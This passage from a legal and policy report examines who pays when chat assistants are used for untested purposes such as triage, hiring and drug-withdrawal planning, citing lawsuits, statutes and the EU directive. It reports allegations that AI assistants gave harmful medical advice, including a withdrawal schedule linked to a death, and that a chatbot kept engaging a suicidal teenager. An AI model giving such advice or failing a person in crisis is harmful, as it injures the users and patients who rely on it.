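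When a model affects people other than its users, as with the hospital and the recruiter, the regulator should count the people affected rather than the users. The AI Now Institute stresses that organisations often use AI systems on others. A hundred hospitals might have only 2,000 triage nurses but three million emergency patients a year. The regulator should therefore count patients for triage and applicants for hiring.

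### Objections to the trigger

The rule would leave the first 50,000 people unprotected, which is a serious drawback, especially for dangerous uses. There may be no serious injuries among 50,000 people asking about sunburn, but several deaths could occur among 3,000 people asking how much insulin to inject. The regulator should set lower thresholds where errors are more dangerous, and should be able to order a test early if it receives a few credible reports of harm. It would have to guess at the danger when setting thresholds, because the error rate would not be known before the test.

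Developers might avoid the duty to test by counting badly or by sorting conversations into vague categories. The FDA's estimate for children came from what doctors reported, so it didn't depend on the manufacturer. An AI regulator could run its own surveys of what people ask chat assistants and compare the results with the companies' figures.

Perhaps the hardest objection to a testing requirement is that a company could block the use instead. A patient who can't get a doctor's appointment would then lose an answer that might have been better than what he found elsewhere. He might switch to an open-weight model with fewer safeguards, whose use nobody tracks. A large developer is less likely to block the use if the test is cheap, but a small one with a few hundred thousand dollars to spend might well block medical uses altogether. A public fund, financed by a levy on the largest developers,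 could pay for the small developer's tests.

A developer could also replace a model before a trial with real patients ends. The simulated conversations are easier to repeat, so a developer could run them on every new version and repeat the trial only if the results got worse or the assistant began to behave differently. The regulator would have to keep some of the cases secret, or developers would train their models on those cases.

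Rare uses would never reach the threshold. Nobody would have to test how well an assistant advises parents of children with juvenile dermatomyositis, just as nobody was required to run a trial to get methotrexate's label changed. A levy could pay for some of these tests too, but it might not raise enough. The NIH programme has paid for useful studies of old drugs for two decades and still can't afford the large trials that would settle whether the drugs work.

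## Who pays when an untested use causes harm

When an untested use injures someone, the injured person bears the loss unless a court makes somebody else pay. American courts have had decades to work out who that should be for off-label drugs. They have hardly started to do so for AI, although plaintiffs are now bringing many cases.

### What an injured person has to prove

An American who sues over a product usually claims negligence, defective design or failure to warn, and often all three. A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have. In most states, a design is defective if a feasible alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A company fails to warn if it leaves out a warning that would have reduced such a risk.

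Each claim depends on what the company could have foreseen. A negligent company is liable for the kinds of harm it should have expected, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact chain of events. A product's design has to be reasonably safe for the ways people will actually use it, including some foolish ones, which is why carmakers must plan for crashes. The duty to warn covers dangers that the company knew about or should have discovered. So a developer can't defend itself just by saying it never tested a use, if a reasonable company would have tested it.

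In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The review of simulated withdrawal schedules described earlier would cost about $100,000. If it would prevent seven seizures a year, each costing the victim $50,000, the expected saving is $350,000, and a developer that skipped the review would be negligent. If it would prevent only one, the saving is $50,000, and skipping the review would be reasonable. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the formula shows why a company might owe a test to 70,000 users of a drug-withdrawal planner and not to seven parents asking about a rare disease.

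### Malpractice and the label

A doctor who prescribes off-label isn't negligent for that reason alone, because the label is only part of the evidence about what competent colleagues would have done. In *Ramon v. Farr* (1989), a doctor had given a woman in labour a type of anaesthetic injection that the manufacturer's leaflet didn't recommend. Utah's Supreme Court held that the jury could consider the leaflet, but that the leaflet did not set the standard of care by itself. Minnesota's courts have been stricter, expecting a doctor who departs from the manufacturer's recommendations to explain why.

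American doctors mostly don't have to tell patients that a use is off-label either. An Ohio appeals court ruled this way in 1996, in a case about screws a surgeon had put in a patient's spine, because it didn't consider a product's regulatory status a medical risk. The Chinese court that made a hospital pay for the same omission took the opposite view.

If the hospital's triage nurse sends a man with chest pain back to his seat on the assistant's advice, his family can sue the hospital in the ordinary way. The nurse's decision would still be compared with what a competent nurse would have done, so following the assistant's advice is a poor defense if the symptoms were plain. It is less clear what a careful hospital should do before it starts using such a tool, because courts don't yet have a settled practice to compare it with. If most hospitals adopt untested triage assistants, that practice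 may become the standard, as happened with trazodone for sleep.

Malpractice law gives a patient at home no claim against a chat assistant. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, malpractice standards apply to licensed professionals, not algorithms, and no court has yet defined what a reasonable AI system would do.

### When a warning to the doctor is enough

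A drug company normally has to warn only the prescribing doctor, who counts as a "learned intermediary" between the company and the patient. A federal appeals court first used the phrase in 1966. If the company gave the doctor an adequate warning and the doctor didn't pass it on, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

The rule assumes that a doctor weighs the risks for each patient, and some courts have not applied it when no doctor does. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he had received at a mass immunisation clinic, where no doctor had considered his case. The court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached him.

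*Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) added an exception for advertising. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm, to women on television and in magazines. Women who suffered side effects sued, and Wyeth replied that it had warned their doctors. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that markets directly to patients can't rely on their doctors to warn them. But it presumed that a warning was adequate if it met the FDA's advertising rules. Few other states have followed, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to in 2012.

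The patient hardly needs the Perez exception, though it would fit ChatGPT well because OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records to it. There is no prescriber to warn, so his case looks more like the vaccine clinic case than the contraceptive case, and the ordinary rule that a seller must warn its customers should apply.

The hospital case is harder, because the triage nurse does stand between the model and the patients. OpenAI could argue that it only had to warn the hospital, but the warning would need enough detail for the nurse to act on. A developer that has never studied the model's use in triage can say little more than that the model makes mistakes. The automation-bias experiments also give courts a reason to doubt that the nurse judges each case independently.

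Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a statutory version of the rule in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their model to serve a client, provided the developer publishes the model's specifications and known limits. The bill appears not to have got out of committee. It usefully offers protection in exchange for information, but developers can only publish limits they know about, so the shield could favour the developer that tested least.

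### The duty to keep warning

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine and nausea. A clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a fast method that let it reach an artery. She developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned about the drug entering an artery but did not forbid the fast method. At least twenty earlier patients had suffered gangrene and amputation after Phenergan injections.

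Levine settled with the clinic and then sued Wyeth. A jury awarded her about $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to allow for the settlement. Wyeth argued that because the FDA had approved its label, no state jury could find it inadequate. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so the manufacturer stays responsible for its label for as long as the drug is on sale.

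A drugmaker's duty to warn can extend to off-label use. Doctors often prescribed Wyeth's stomach drug Reglan for much longer than the twelve weeks its label recommended, and a woman who took it for more than a year developed a disabling movement disorder. She said Wyeth knew that the risk from such long use was far higher than the label stated. A federal appeals court let her claim go to a jury in 2006.

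Patients who took the generic version of the same drug had less recourse. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to warn, because those manufacturers must copy the brand's label and can't change it on their own. Most trazodone and gabapentin prescriptions are generic, so many off-label patients have nobody to sue over the label.

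Those decisions base the duty to warn on control over the warning. On that reasoning, the developer of a chat assistant has a very strong duty. It can see from its logs that people are asking about withdrawal, and it can add a specific warning to every such answer overnight without a regulator's permission. A developer of open-weight models can do less after release, though it can still publish what it learns.

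### *Garcia* and whether an app is a product

Strict product liability makes sellers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful, but it applies only to products. The main issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with a character on the company's app.

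In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expression within it. She was not ready at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The claim against Google also survived, partly on the theory that the company had supplied a component.

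The ruling was a preliminary decision by a single trial court, and the judge did not treat AI advice itself as a product. People often read the ruling too broadly. The Petrie-Flom Center's article, for example, takes it as a sign that courts may soon judge the advice that way. No appeals court will review the ruling, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

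The distinction between design and content matters to the patient because his complaint is that an answer was wrong, and American courts have been reluctant to treat wrong information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a reference book had led them to think were safe. The court held that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book aren't a product. It treated aviation charts differently because pilots use them more like instruments. A dosing schedule that a chat assistant works out for one patient seems closer to the chart than to the mushroom book, but a court could decide either way. He would do better to argue that the design was at fault because the assistant gave him a schedule without asking what else he was taking.

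### *Raine* and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in state court in San Francisco, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its rules on such conversations before he died.

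In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything caused the death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required parental consent for anyone under 18 and banned using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had already been at risk for years.

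A use can be unauthorised and still foreseeable. OpenAI's ban on self-harm shows that the company had thought of it, much as a label that warns against giving a drug to children shows that the maker expected someone to try. In California, a user's misuse defeats a product claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, it reduces the award. So the terms of use may reduce what OpenAI has to pay in cases like this one, but they are unlikely to be a complete defence.

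OpenAI has a better argument on causation. Adam's history, the advice to seek help and the steps he took to get around the safeguards are all relevant to whether a different design would have saved him. A jury would have to decide that question on disputed evidence.

OpenAI makes a stronger form of the foreseeability argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts have traditionally been slow to make a seller pay for a customer's deliberate crime. The patient with the sedative commits no crime, and his use of the assistant is very close to what OpenAI's health announcements describe.

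### The 2026 lawsuits

Two of the newer suits are about medical advice. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug and that she died as a result. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other suit, a Florida pastor says that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If the epilepsy case reaches judgment, it will be the closest guide to what the patient in this report could recover.

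Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but largely identical suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, with dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the examples. These suits resemble the advertising cases against DoNotPay and Workado more than injury claims, and any penalties would go mainly to the states.

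Many of the private cases in California are now in one coordinated proceeding, so that a single judge can handle the issues they share. No suit against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Courts in nine states are hearing overlapping claims, so their rulings may differ for some years.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European legislation has settled one of the questions that *Garcia* left open. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software among the products whose manufacturers must pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. The preamble includes software that people access over the internet. A court must consider how the company presented the product and the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", so an untested use counts if anyone could have expected it.

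The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Such requirements would probably include the AI Act's high-risk requirements once they apply. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

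A company escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so this defence does not protect a developer that left a use untested when it could have found the problem by having pharmacists read a few hundred conversations. Member states may abolish the defence for some products.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of private data, so it does not cover losing a job.

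If a component is defective, its maker and the maker of the finished product are both liable, and the victim can recover full compensation from either. Someone else's carelessness, such as a nurse's, doesn't reduce the compensation, though the victim's own carelessness can. A company can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

The new rules may also not cover wrong advice, because the preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A chat assistant's answers are much harder to separate from the software that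 generates them, and giving answers is the product's whole purpose. Still, OpenAI would certainly cite the newspaper case, and no court has ruled on whether its reasoning applies to chat assistants.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November, so a claim over it might fall under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A later update could bring the model under the new rules if it changes the product substantially, but nobody yet knows how large a change to a language model would count as substantial.

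Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and some will be late. Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and the federal gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post on an Austrian small-business blog. Austria had only a ministry draft when the post was written on 4 December. In June, the law firm Faegre Drinker reported that many governments were making no visible progress and that the published drafts already differed.

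Victims are worse off when a country misses the deadline for putting an EU directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so an injured person can't normally enforce it directly against a private company. The patient in a late country would have to rely on the old national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for the delay.

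In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a companion directive to make it easier to prove negligence by AI companies. It dropped the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs claims based on fault.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or selling an unreasonably dangerous system. The federal government and the states could sue as well.

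A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. Otherwise the claim would be against the developer. The hospital might well count as having modified the system, because it wrote its own instructions and connected the model to its own patients. The recruiter's employer would count as misusing the assistant only if hiring was outside the intended use and the recruiter knew it.

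As with the EU AI Act, much would depend on who defines the intended use. A developer could define it narrowly in the small print and then describe most accidents as misuse. The word "intentionally" limits this tactic, because people who have never read the small print can hardly violate it intentionally. The bill also bars developers from using contracts to take away people's rights under it or to unreasonably limit their own liability.

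The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Knowledge, control, profit and the ability to pay

There are decent reasons to make each party pay. The developer knows the model and can protect everyone who uses it with one correction. The deployer knows the setting and can stop the use at any time. Both earn or save money from the use. The usual idea in tort law is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to prevent it.

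Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that putting the whole burden on one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Some risks only appear when one company's model is combined with another's software. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to such organisations, funded the research, though the proposal would bring suppliers into the scope of regulation, which isn't obviously in Microsoft's interest.

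The principle is right, but "according to contribution" is hard to apply to a single accident. Suppose a small clinic uses a triage assistant like the hospital's and a patient dies. A court sets the loss at €600,000 and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the clinic and 40% to the developer. The clinic can pay only €200,000 from its insurance and savings. If each party owes only its own share, as in many American states, the patient's widow gets €200,000 from the clinic and €240,000 from the developer, which leaves her €160,000 short. Under the EU directive she can collect the full €600,000, because the developer has to cover what the clinic can't pay. The developer may then try to recover the €160,000 from the clinic, probably without success.

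The European result seems fairer because the developer chose to sell to small clinics and can spread the loss over millions of customers, while the widow had no say. But a developer that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes will raise its prices, demand insurance, or refuse to sell for medical uses, and small clinics will be affected most. Insurance may not cover these losses, because American insurers began adding exclusions for generative AI to standard business policies in 2026.

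Contracts can override how a court divides liability. OpenAI's 2025 business terms promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed copyright or patents, but required customers to cover OpenAI against claims arising from applications they built. The terms also capped OpenAI's own liability at roughly a year's fees. Under such terms, a hospital that builds a triage assistant could end up paying the whole loss, even if a court thought the model was 40% to blame. The EU directive doesn't prevent this, because its ban on excluding liability protects only the injured person. The directive does protect small software makers when a larger company has agreed not to pass a loss back to them, but it gives small customers no matching protection.

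A sensible reform would bar a developer from shifting losses to a deployer if they came from a failure the developer knew about and didn't disclose, or would have found by testing a use it advertised. The deployer would still pay for losses caused by its own choices, such as ignoring a warning or not having a nurse check the ratings. This would give each side a reason to tell the other what it knows, which the current clauses do not.

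For injuries that nobody could reasonably have prevented, a fund may work better than a lawsuit. After a wave of claims drove several American companies out of making vaccines, Congress set up a compensation programme in 1986, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people don't have to prove anyone was at fault. The programme relies on a list of injuries that doctors accept as probable effects of each vaccine, and no such list exists for chat assistants. The EU directive allows governments to compensate victims from a scheme when no liable company can pay.

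### Dividing the loss in the three cases

| | United States | European Union | What courts have not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Employer, under discrimination law | Employer, under equality and data protection law | Whether the developer of a general assistant can share the bill |
| Man who dies in the waiting room | Hospital, for malpractice; perhaps OpenAI | Hospital as manufacturer, and perhaps OpenAI as component maker, each for the full sum | Whether a general model is defective because it does badly at an untested task |
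| Man who has a seizure | Perhaps OpenAI, less his own share of fault | Perhaps OpenAI, less his own share of fault | Whether a wrong answer is a defect in a product |

An applicant rejected after a recruiter ranked candidates with ChatGPT has not suffered the kind of injury that product liability usually covers. She would have to sue the employer for discrimination, and the employer is liable for a biased decision whether a person or a program suggested it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company selling software for screening applicants could itself be liable as the employers' agent, because its tools allegedly took part in rejecting people. In 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. OpenAI is further removed from the hiring decision, since it sells a general-purpose assistant and never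 agreed to screen applicants. The proposed AI LEAD Act would cover financial harm, so it might give the applicant a claim that she lacks today. In both the United States and Europe, she would first have to find out that she had been ranked.

In the United States, the dead man's family would sue the hospital first, and would probably succeed if a competent nurse would have spotted the heart attack. To hold OpenAI liable as well, they would have to overcome a rule that protects suppliers of ordinary components. For example, a company that sells sound steel isn't liable for a badly designed ladder unless it helped to design the ladder. OpenAI would argue that its model is like the steel. The family would answer that the model itself was defective because it tended to underrate chest pain, and that OpenAI was advertising clinical products to hospitals at the time.

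In the EU, a hospital that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Januschewsky reassures small firms that merely using AI internally doesn't make them manufacturers, which is probably right for an accountant drafting letters with ChatGPT, but this hospital built its own system. In 2001, the Court of Justice held that public funding didn't take a Danish hospital's own defective fluid, which had ruined a donated kidney, outside the product liability rules. The court rejected an argument very similar to one a public hospital might make here, that treating patients free of charge isn't a commercial activity.

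OpenAI could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the hospital's design or instructions. That puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the model better, which is a reason to think the hospital would not pay alone.

**The patient** has the least precedent behind his claim but the strongest argument in principle. OpenAI controls everything from the model to the words on his screen, and it could easily have foreseen that people would ask a health assistant how to stop taking a pill. American courts have generally not let sellers use contract terms to avoid strict liability to injured consumers, so the terms of use shouldn't defeat his claim. A jury might still find him partly at fault for not calling his doctor. If it valued his injury at $400,000 and put 30% of the blame on him, he would get $280,000.

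He would also have to prove that the schedule caused the seizure, which is difficult because he could have had one on a doctor's schedule too. The conversation is his best evidence, and he should save it before he does anything else. If he has deleted it, a court in the EU could order OpenAI to produce whatever it still has, and could presume the assistant defective if the company refused.
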